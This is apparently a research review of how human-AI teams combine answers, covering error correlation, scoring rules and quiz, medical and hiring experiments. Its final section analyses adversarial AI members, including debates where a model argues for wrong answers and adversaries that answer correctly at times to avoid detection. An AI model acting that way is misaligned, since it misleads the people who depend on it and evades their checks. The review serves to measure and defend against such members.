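If a person tends to be wrong on the same questions as the AI, the pair can correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. The correlation between their errors measures this tendency. It is zero when the errors are independent and positive when the two are wrong together more often than by chance. The table shows how this correlation affects the pair with accuracies of 60% and 90%.

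| Error correlation | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | Disagreements to settle correctly to match the AI | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 8.9% | 38.9% | 81.3% | 98.9% |
| 0 | 6.0% | 36.0% | 85.7% | 96.0% |
| 0.20 | 3.1% | 33.1% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| 0.41 | 0% | 30.0% | 100% | 90.0% |

The errors of this pair can have a correlation of at most 0.41. At that point the person is wrong on every question that the AI gets wrong, so choosing between their answers can't improve on the AI. The same correlation leaves much more room for improvement when the members are about equally accurate. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human groups and AI models, but there the groups were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, compared with about 21.7% if their errors had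 been independent. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini were more strongly correlated, at 0.60, so a group of people could add more to either model than the other model could.

Showing people the AI's suggestions can reduce this advantage. In the same study, unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. Groups that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right on only 20.6% of them, so the opportunity was about 7.1% instead of 12.7%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5% for unaided groups and 61.7% for groups that saw suggestions, because the latter did better on the questions Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues could not establish that they had assigned people to conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The result is still a good reason to collect people's private answers before showing them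 the AI's.

Log-odds weights can make a team less accurate than its best member when members' errors are correlated. Suppose the three people in the example team all learned their trivia from the same book and always give the same answer. The rule derived earlier lets them overrule the AI when all three disagree with it, so they would now overrule it in every disagreement. The team would score 60%, 15 points less than the AI alone.

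Shapley and Grofman propose treating such people as a bloc, working out the bloc's accuracy, and giving it one weight. The bloc here has the weight of a single 60% member, so the team always gives the AI's answer and scores 75%. They suggest the method remains a good approximation if blocs are only slightly correlated with one another.

Unanimous agreement can even be a sign that the answer is wrong. In another of their examples, one of three members is always wrong, but nobody knows which one. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 81% of the time. A unanimous answer must be wrong, so a team that followed the majority but reversed unanimous answers would be right 82% of the time, though no set of weights can reproduce that rule.

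Weighting votes by accuracy can add little when a panel is made up only of AIs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), it raised the score of a panel of language-model judges on one dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%. Both scores were about 22 points below what independent judges would have achieved. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat every method of combining the votes.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's information as independent when it partly repeats what the person already knows. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and a very strong AI would be more accurate without the person. The team is more accurate than either one alone only when the AI's strength falls between those extremes, and this range narrows as the overlap grows.

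Deciding how much influence to give an AI is harder when its accuracy is unknown. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study numerical forecasts scored by squared error. A forecaster who knows only that the AI is at least slightly informative can guarantee an improvement by moving slightly toward the AI's forecast, if their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, or the forecaster's own errors are large enough, to make up for the correlation. In data from forecasting and social science, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

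### A formula that fails a simple check

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, offer a formula for the best accuracy a pair can reach by combining answers and confidence:

team accuracy = a + e × Φ((d − κ) / √2)

Here a is the better member's accuracy and e is that member's error rate. Each member has a value for how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and d is the lower of the two. κ corrects for correlated errors and equals zero when the errors are uncorrelated. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5.

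The formula gives an impossible result for two people who answer two-option questions by tossing coins. Each is right half the time, their errors are uncorrelated, and their confidence is uninformative, so d and κ are both zero. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, but no way of combining two coin tosses can be right more than half the time. For the pair with accuracies of 60% and 90%, the formula gives 95% when confidence is uninformative, but the pair can't beat 90% without some sign of who is right. The formula also contradicts a proof in the same paper that rules which ignore confidence never beat the better member.

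Guo and colleagues also claim that no rule based on answers and confidence can produce a gain once the error correlation passes a threshold. They illustrate this with two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.80. The two would still disagree on 7.5% of cases. If the more confident radiologist were right in 60% of those, using that radiologist's answer would raise the pair's score to 75.75%, a small gain that the claim rules out. Under the paper's own bell-curve model of confidence, two equally accurate members can gain at any correlation below 1 by adding up their evidence.

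The paper reports a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and observed team accuracy on image-labelling data. This is weak evidence for the formula, because any prediction that starts from the better member's accuracy will tend to correlate with the team's. Researchers are better off calculating the opportunity and the risk directly from private answers.

If they also have confidence ratings, they can fit a model to the ratings. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a model for image classification that allows for differences in how people and algorithms express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts such a model and estimates the correlation from the data instead of assuming it.

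### What the points score rewards

Log-odds weights describe how a team should divide influence if it wants the best joint answer. The points score of *Learning to Lie* pays people for dividing influence in a different way. Its formula is

Score = 1ᵀAp,

where A is the influence matrix, with one row per person, and p is a column that has a 1 for each member who was correct and a 0 for each who was not. Multiplying A by p gives the weight that each person placed on correct members, and 1ᵀ adds up the results.

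Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe divide their points as in the earlier influence matrix. Ana and the AI answered Ulm, and Ben and Chloe answered Munich.

| Points given by | To Ana (Ulm) | To Ben (Munich) | To Chloe (Munich) | To the AI (Ulm) | Points scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Chloe | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 |

Ulm is correct, so the team scores 200 out of a possible 300. Had Munich been correct, it would have scored the other 100. (The instructions that *Learning to Lie* gave to language models contain a slip in this calculation. In their example, members who received 25 and 20 points are correct, but the stated score is 55 instead of 45.)

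*Learning to Lie* says that the score "encourages an accurate appraisal of team members", but it only encourages players to show which answer they think is likeliest, not how likely they think it is. Suppose Ben thinks Ulm is 70% likely to be correct. If he places a share x of his points on members who said Ulm, his expected score is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.4x. This rises with x, so he does best by placing all his points on those members. He would do the same if he thought Ulm was 51% likely, or 99%. A player who spreads the points might be expressing doubt, avoiding risk, or just being polite to teammates.

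The best division for voting scores poorly by this measure. If everyone in the example team gave 17.5 points to each person and 47.5 to the AI, the average score would be 67.1 points per person. Giving everything to the AI would average 75. The best strategy is to use the log-odds weights to choose an answer and then put all 100 points on members who gave it, which averages 75.6.

Moving points between members who gave the same answer also doesn't change the score. Chloe could move all 40 of the AI's points to Ana and the team would still score 200. The score therefore gives her no reason to report whether she trusted Ana or the AI, which an influence matrix should show. Participants in the experiment divided their points after seeing everyone's answers, so this problem arose whenever the AI agreed with somebody.

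The score also does not show whether the team would have given the right joint answer. Suppose each of the three people votes for the answer on which they placed more points. If each places 60 points on Ulm, the team scores 180 and answers correctly. If one places 100 on Ulm and the others place 40 each, the team also scores 180, but Munich wins by two votes to one. When there are two possible answers and points are whole numbers, a team with any score from 102 to 198 could have given either a right or a wrong joint answer.

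A quadratic rule gives people a reason to report what they believe. If a person places a share r of the points on the correct answer, the score is 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²), so the penalty grows with the square of the share placed elsewhere. The table shows Ben's expected score under each rule if he thinks Ulm is 70% likely to be correct.

| Share Ben places on Ulm | Expected points score | Expected quadratic score |
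|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 70% | 58 | 79 |
| 100% | 70 | 70 |

Under the quadratic rule, Ben does best by reporting exactly 70%. Squared error works the same way in the forecasts that Byun and Wilder study, where the best report is the forecaster's expected value. This assumes that players want the highest average score. The quadratic rule is also harder to explain to players than adding up points.

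Changing the formula doesn't separate Ana's influence from the AI's when they agree, because Ben's score still depends only on the total he places on Ulm. Before Ben sees any answers, a researcher could measure his trust in each member by asking him how likely each one is to be right and applying the quadratic rule to each probability separately. The probabilities needn't add up to 100%, so he could express high or low trust in everyone at once. The team could also convert them directly into log-odds weights.

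## Do human-AI teams do better than their best member?

In experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, people working with an AI scored lower on average than the better of the two did alone. This finding comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In newer experiments, some teams clearly beat their best member and others fell far short.

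### The record up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so that tests with different scales could be compared. On average, the human-AI combinations did slightly worse than the better of the people or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the people alone (g = +0.64). So adding AI helped people on average, but using only the better of the two would have helped more.

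The results varied widely, depending mainly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI alone beat the people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI.

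The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), a group that includes most intellective tasks. The average was +0.19 on tasks such as writing text or making images, but with only 34 results, the true figure could be zero. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a measurable difference. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if it lets people check the answer.

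These comparisons use averages instead of each pair's own better member. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* does the same. In that study, people who could revise an AI's stock orders averaged 0.534 on the performance score, compared with 0.484 for the better of people alone and the AI alone.

### A quiz team that beat both of its AIs

The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* is a clearer success, and its questions had demonstrably correct answers. Nine teams, made up of 23 experienced trivia players, worked with 16 AI systems. Entrants in an open competition had built these systems on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Before each round or game, teams picked two AIs, which they knew only by nickname. The table covers 1,440 answers to the questions that teams discussed.

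| Whose answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| At least one of the people's answer and the two AIs' | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

Neither AI's accuracy can exceed the share of questions that at least one of the two got right, so the teams beat the better of their AIs by at least four points on average. The people were much less accurate on their own than the teams were, so this is good evidence of synergy.

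The final score is also slightly higher than the share of questions on which any team member started with the correct answer. Teams sometimes worked out a new answer after reading the AIs' explanations. The automatic grader may also have marked some correct AI answers as wrong.

The study's other figures don't quite add up to 81.7%. People kept a correct answer 98.0% of the time and adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which would give a team score of 78.2%. Teams also found the correct answer in "5.5% of cases" where nobody had started with it. The total is 79.2% if this means 5.5% of those questions and 83.7% if it means 5.5% of all questions, both still higher than 77.6%.

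The under-reliance rate of 3.9% is less trustworthy. Its denominator is 998 questions on which the people were wrong and an AI had the correct answer. But the people were right on 42.8% of 1,440 questions, so they should have been wrong on only about 824. The 998 questions and the 666 used for the over-reliance rate also add up to 1,664, more than the number of decisions in the dataset. Some decisions must have been counted twice, or the two rates come from different data.

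The formula also counts only teams that kept their wrong answer, so a team that switched to another wrong answer doesn't count as an error. When people didn't know the answer and had to work out which AI did, they succeeded 83.3% of the time. A failure rate of about 17% is a better guide to how hard it was to choose between AIs. (The rise from 27% to 75% over the tournament presumably covers only harder questions, since no round exceeded 75%.)

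### When an AI agrees with a wrong answer

Teams had the most trouble when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other AI was right. They failed in 20 of 31 such cases (64.5%), compared with 2.0% of the other questions where they were wrong and an AI could have corrected them. With only 31 cases, the true failure rate in this situation could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 79%. Teams that were confident in their first answer kept it in 17 of 21 cases, and unsure teams kept theirs in 3 of 10.

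The published counts suggest that the teams were following a sensible rule, although *AI, Take the Wheel* calls this confirmation bias. On at least 183 questions, the people were right, one AI agreed with them and the other AI didn't. Leaving aside questions that everybody got wrong, a team that always kept an answer backed by one AI would have been right in at least 183 of 214 such disagreements, or 86%. To do better, a team would have needed to spot the 31 exceptions.

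The cues that teams mentioned in the video recordings are hard to rank by usefulness. When teams adopted an answer that both AIs had given, they were right every time. But the coded decisions include only cases where at least one available answer was correct, so they leave out most of the cases where both AIs made the same mistake. When teams had no agreed AI answer to follow, they mostly relied on their own knowledge, and were right in 91% of those cases. When they followed the AI's confidence score, they were right in 6 of 11 cases (55%), which is a small sample.

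Teams also judged explanations by features that were only weakly related to whether the answer was right. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted which explanation a team would choose. The presence of quotation marks predicted the choice 70% of the time but was a weak sign of correctness. A rating of how well the AI had understood the question predicted correctness 76% of the time but was only weakly related to teams' choices. Citing specific clues from the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and teams' choices.

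### Refusing an answer in advance

Muting an AI required a different kind of judgment because the team had to decide whether to trust it before seeing its answer. On questions where the first player to buzz answered for the whole team, a wrong answer could lose the team five points and shut it out of the question. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

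The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes, compared with 20.0% for the people. By muting the AIs, teams gained an estimated 79% of the points that perfect timing would have gained them, even though 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had stayed silent. Still, it suggests that a team can benefit from an AI's knowledge without letting it act alone.

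### Talking a question over with an AI

The quiz players saw fixed answers and explanations that they could not ask about. In Sheffer, Miron and colleagues' (2025) *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, people and AIs each answered multiple-choice medical questions alone, discussed them in ordinary conversation and then answered again. The table tracks whichever member scored highest at the start.

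| Team | Best member before | Same member after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Three AIs | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Three medical students | 80.3% | 85.3% |
| One medical student and GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 82.7% |

The all-AI teams used Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the pairs, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.0% after discussion. The two models ended up with nearly the same accuracy, which was lower than the stronger model's initial accuracy. The models in the trio also converged, reaching roughly the accuracy that a majority vote would have achieved before discussion.

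The students who discussed the questions did better than the most accurate among them had done alone. A second attempt doesn't explain the gain, because in a control group that answered twice without talking, the best members' accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.1%. The pairs with GPT-4 Turbo had no control group. GPT-4 Turbo may have improved partly because it had more text to work through before answering again.

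GPT-4 Turbo was the stronger partner in 26 of the 30 pairs, and its accuracy in those pairs rose from 77.4% to 83.0%. In one conversation, it had given a wrong answer with low confidence, and the student corrected it by citing a rule about prescribing for children. In another, a student with the right answer gave it up because GPT-4 Turbo disagreed.

The students chose to discuss 562 of the 1,550 questions (36%). They tended to pick questions they were unsure about, which were also harder for GPT-4 Turbo. It was right on 75.3% of them, compared with 90.1% of another 774 questions on which students saw its answer but didn't discuss it. On those 774, the students' final accuracy was 90.8%, almost the same as the AI's. Across both sets, the students' final accuracy was about 87%, compared with about 84% for GPT-4 Turbo's first answers. The gain over the AI was therefore closer to three points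 than to six, and nearly all of it came from the discussed questions.

### Potential Conversation Synergy

Sheffer and colleagues proposed a measure, Potential Conversation Synergy (PCS), to predict which teams will gain from talking. It estimates how much the more accurate partner could gain by adopting the other's answers at the right levels of confidence. A researcher sorts the questions by how confident the better partner was, then compares the two partners' accuracy at each level:

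PCS = 100 × Σ (n / N) × max(0, other partner's accuracy − better partner's accuracy)

Here n is the number of questions at one confidence level, N is the total number of questions, and Σ sums over all levels. A level contributes zero if the better partner is more accurate at that level.

Sheffer and colleagues measured GPT-4 Turbo's confidence by asking it each question ten times and counting how often it repeated the answer it had given in the conversation. They converted the counts to a scale from 0 to 5. On 106 of 561 questions, the better partner's confidence was 2 or less. The better partner was right on 24.5% of these, and the other partner on 67.0%. Using the other partner's answers on those questions instead of the better partner's would raise accuracy by 8.0 percentage points (106/561 × 42.5).

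The AI pairs had a PCS of zero because the weaker model was not more accurate than the stronger one at any level of confidence. For trios, PCS is based on when a lone dissenter should overrule the other two. It was 2.9 points for the students and zero for the AIs. PCS was higher in the two experiments where discussion helped, but discussion can improve accuracy by more than PCS. The student trios' majority answers improved by 6.9 points, perhaps because members combined partial knowledge.

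The measure is a weak predictor of how much an individual team will gain. Sheffer and colleagues calculated it separately for 56 groups and tested whether a relationship fitted on some groups predicted the gains of the others. It explained about 9% of the variation (a cross-validated R² of 0.09). Even that figure may overstate how well the measure predicts gains, because the 56 included both all-AI groups, which tended not to gain, and groups with people in them, which tended to. Knowing only whether a group included a person might have predicted the gains about as well. The researchers didn't assemble groups to have a high or low PCS, so the experiment doesn't show that raising it would make discussion more useful.

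### Doctors, patients and a stronger AI

In several medical experiments, the AI alone has outscored the people it was meant to help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

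*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* also describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. Both trials graded reasoning against a rubric, so their scores aren't simple counts of correct answers.

A more structured exchange produced a larger gain in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised GPT each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so there was no sign that clinicians working with it outperformed it, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

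In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), members of the public did far worse with AI help than the AI did alone. The researchers gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

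The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of identifying one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

The transcripts show that the teams lost accuracy in two ways. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, often because people hadn't given them enough information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Second, people failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that people eventually listed, 39% were correct,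 only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

The AI's solo score is a high baseline here, because the models had read a complete description written by doctors, which a patient at home wouldn't have. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

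### Combining answers without a conversation

Researchers can avoid these communication problems by having people and AIs answer separately, then combining their answers with a formula. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did this with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their own lists of five diagnoses.

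A program first matched different names for the same disease. It then scored each diagnosis by its place on each list, giving 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It gave more weight to physicians and AIs that had been more accurate on other cases. If a physician with a weight of 1 ranked pneumonia second and an AI with a weight of 1.5 ranked it first, pneumonia would score 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points.

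Combined groups of physicians and AIs were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only AIs. Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding even one physician to a model generally improved its accuracy, because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the AI's list left out the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in about a third of those.

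Shi and colleagues also combined separate answers, but their selection rules did not improve accuracy on average. A perfect choice between the human groups' answers and Sonnet's would have been right on 78.0% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. One likely reason the two studies' results differ is that Zöller and colleagues used open-ended questions, on which agreement is strong evidence of a correct answer. Shi and colleagues had to choose between two conflicting answers, with only unreliable confidence scores to guide them.

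### An AI that doesn't know the answer

An AI can also improve a team's accuracy without offering an answer. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, GPT-5 moderated the discussion but never saw the candidates' ratings. Whenever someone posted a message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, and arguing against an emerging consensus. It sent the highest-scoring response if that score was above 70.

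The AI wrote to the whole group in one condition and privately to individual members in another. In each of these conditions, 26 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 without the AI. The gain was 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41 points.

The best-member baseline doesn't suit this task, because no member had enough information to be sure of the answer. Each member's facts favoured a different candidate out of the three, so choosing a random member's favourite would have been right about a third of the time. The groups without an AI did no better than this, although the comparison is harsh on them because their vote had to be unanimous.

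Each group had six facts about the right candidate that were each known to only one member. Groups without the AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of these facts, and groups with the AI in their shared chat mentioned 2.3. In groups whose members received private messages from the AI, the messages had no clear effect on this number, but the groups spent less of their discussion repeating facts that everyone already had. Groups in both AI conditions also sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. The experiment can't show which of these changes raised accuracy. It had no condition in which members received only a fixed reminder to share what only they knew, so the benefit of an AI that adapts to the conversation is unclear.

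An AI that looks up facts may help in a similar way. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) found that such an AI raised groups' accuracy in picking baseball winners from 60.0% to 76.4%. It didn't help them predict the number of runs. Three of the four researchers work for the company behind the AI.

### Recognising an answer you couldn't find

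Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that helps explain why some teams succeed. It kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews but better at identifying birds. The table compares these two tasks with three of the newer experiments.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
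|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis by clinicians | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Medical questions that students discussed | 54% | 75% | about 82% |
| Quiz tournament | 43% | 59% | 82% |

The first two rows fit the rule that teams gain when people are better than the AI, but the last two don't. The AI led by 22 points on the students' questions and 17 on the quiz, similar to its 18-point lead on hotel reviews. Yet the students and quiz players scored higher with the AI than it did alone, while the people judging hotel reviews scored lower.

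A better explanation is that the students and quiz players could often recognise a correct answer they hadn't found themselves, which is the third of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability. A quiz player who can't think of an answer may still see that the AI's suggestion fits every clue. A hotel review, by contrast, may contain nothing that proves it is fake. Members of the public in Bean and colleagues' study had medical facts but lacked the knowledge to use them.

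The clinicians presumably had that knowledge, but they had less to gain. If human and AI errors had been independent, the clinicians would have been right and the AI wrong on only 7.5% of cases, compared with about 13% for the students.

The evidence is less clear on whether people should answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The quiz players and students answered first, and both groups gained, but the clinicians did about equally well in either order. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups that worked with Gemini correctly answered 21.8% of the questions Gemini had got wrong alone, compared with 36.2% for unaided groups. However, Gemini's help changed more than the order, because it also split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers.

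People may choose a wrong answer even when a correct one is in front of them. Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. Sometimes Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right. In those cases, on a test of spotting deception by AI, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time, while choosing at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so the wrong answers or the arguments for them must have been more convincing, although nobody had designed Sonnet to mislead them.

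## How is a team scored when one member may be trying to mislead it?

An adversarial member is one that tries to lower the team's accuracy, and it may sometimes answer correctly to keep its influence. An AI could become adversarial because an attacker has tampered with it, or because its training gave it a goal that its users don't share. To measure the harm, a researcher needs the team's accuracy with an honest AI, with an adversarial AI and with no AI.

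*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) names the differences between such figures. The honest bonus is how much a team's score rises when it adds an honest member, and the adversarial penalty is how much it falls when the team adds an adversarial one. Their sum, the replacement cost, is how much the score falls when an adversarial member replaces an honest one.

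The table shows these measures for the example team of three people, who are each right 60% of the time, and an AI that is right 75% of the time when honest and always wrong when adversarial.

| Rule | No AI | Honest AI | Always-wrong AI | Honest bonus | Adversarial penalty | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.648 | 0.702 | 0.432 | 0.054 | 0.216 | 0.270 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.648 | 0.756 | 0.216 | 0.108 | 0.432 | 0.540 |

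If votes count equally and the AI is always wrong, the team is right whenever all three people are right (21.6% of questions) and in half of the ties that occur when exactly two are right (half of 43.2%). If votes are instead weighted by the log-odds of each member's normal accuracy, the AI settles the ties, so the team is right only when all three people are.

A team usually doesn't know whether its AI is honest. Including the AI raises the team's expected accuracy as long as the chance that it is adversarial stays below

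honest bonus / (honest bonus + adversarial penalty).

This break-even point is 20% with both equal votes (0.054/0.270) and log-odds weights (0.108/0.540). The two rules agree because ties between equal votes are settled by coin toss, which halves both the bonus and the penalty. That point is 20% because the AI helps this team only if it is more accurate than each of the people, and a 20% chance of being always wrong lowers its expected accuracy from 75% to 60%, the same as each person's.

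The break-even point can depend heavily on the measure used. Nilayam and colleagues had three copies of the language model Llama-3.1-70B debate hard mathematics problems. They then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b, which either answered honestly or followed instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Their main measure was how often honest members who changed their answer ended up with a wrong one. The break-even point for final accuracy in the table below was calculated by applying the same formula to the accuracies they report.

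| Measure | Three copies | Honest newcomer | Adversarial newcomer | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that ended in a wrong answer | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% | 98% |
| Honest members' final accuracy | 42% | 71% | 22% | 59% |

Final accuracy is a better guide than the first row to whether a team should accept a new member, because it includes the harm done when honest members change to a wrong answer. The first row ignores how often members changed their answers, so judged by that row alone, adding an unknown model would almost always seem worthwhile. Members changed their answers 12% of the time among the three copies and 44% of the time with the adversary. Changes to a wrong answer therefore made up about 11% of all the honest members' decisions in the first case and 40% in the second.

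### The worst case

The worst case is the lowest accuracy the adversary could cause. If a team combines its members' votes by a fixed rule, an AI does the most damage by always voting for a wrong answer, so the worst cases for the example team are 0.432 and 0.216. A team that cared only about the worst case would ignore the AI and score 0.648, however much an honest AI could have helped.

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, point out another problem with ranking rules by their worst case. Every rule does badly when the honest members know nothing, so the worst case can't be used to tell the rules apart. Guo and Kong instead use regret, the gap between a rule's result and the result that an all-knowing referee could get from the honest members' answers alone.

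For the example team, the referee would score 0.756 if the AI were honest and 0.648 if it were adversarial. Ignoring the AI therefore has a regret of at most 0.108, which occurs when the AI is honest. The largest regret is 0.216 for equal votes and 0.432 for log-odds weights, both when the AI is always wrong. The team could do slightly better by letting the AI settle a randomly chosen fifth of ties and following the majority of the people in the rest. Its regret would then be 0.086 whether the AI was honest or always wrong.

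That calculation assumes the people know which member to suspect. Guo and Kong study the harder problem in which up to k members may be adversarial and nobody knows which. If the honest members are equally accurate and adversaries are a small enough share of the group, the rule with the lowest worst-case regret (measured by absolute error) discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest, as some sports do with judges' scores. With four members, two options and one possible adversary, this gives the same result as a majority vote with ties broken by a coin toss. Guo and Kong also show that the regret depends on the share of adversaries and not on their number, so one in four is as harmful as 25 in 100.

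A researcher may also want to know whether working in a team protects people from a bad AI. *MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for debates among AI agents, divides an attack's effect on the group by its effect on a single agent. A ratio below one means the group reduced the attack's effect, and a ratio above one means the group amplified it. A similar ratio for the example team compares its loss with that of a single person who always follows the AI. That person's accuracy would fall from 75% to 0% if the AI turned adversarial. The team with log-odds weights loses 54 percentage points, so its ratio is 0.54/0.75, or 0.72. The team avoids 28% of the loss because the three people give the same answer on 28% of questions, and the AI can't outvote them when they do.

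Real groups may be less able to withstand a misleading member, because members can talk one another out of correct answers. *MADBench* cites earlier experiments in which a single adversary lowered the accuracy of three-agent debates by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points.

### Always wrong or sometimes right

An AI that is always wrong does the most damage to a team that never changes how it uses the AI's answers, but it is the easiest adversary for a team that learns. On a question with two options, a team that knows the AI is always wrong can get the correct answer by picking the other option. An AI that is right half the time on such questions gives the team no information.

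An adversary that is sometimes right is also much harder to identify. Suppose a team initially sees a 20% chance that its AI is adversarial, and knows that an honest AI would be right 75% of the time. If adversaries are always wrong, two wrong answers in a row raise that chance to 80%, and one correct answer reduces it to zero. If adversaries are right half the time, a wrong answer only doubles the odds that the AI is adversarial, and a correct answer lowers them by a third. The team would then typically need about 19 questions to become 80% sure, even with perfect arithmetic.

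It would also need to learn the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

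| Experiment | Feedback after each question | AI had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about the question that participants were least sure of, while in the third it was about a correct answer that they were very sure of. The third experiment is the strongest test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong all four times was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance).

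With feedback, people discounted the always-wrong AI, though not completely. They were slower to discount the AI that was right half the time, which is no better than guessing on two-option questions. It persuaded 80% of participants in the first experiment. A fourth experiment used GPT-5 and questions that people had answered with about 90% confidence. An AI that had been right half the time still persuaded 55% of them, compared with 90% for one that had always been right.

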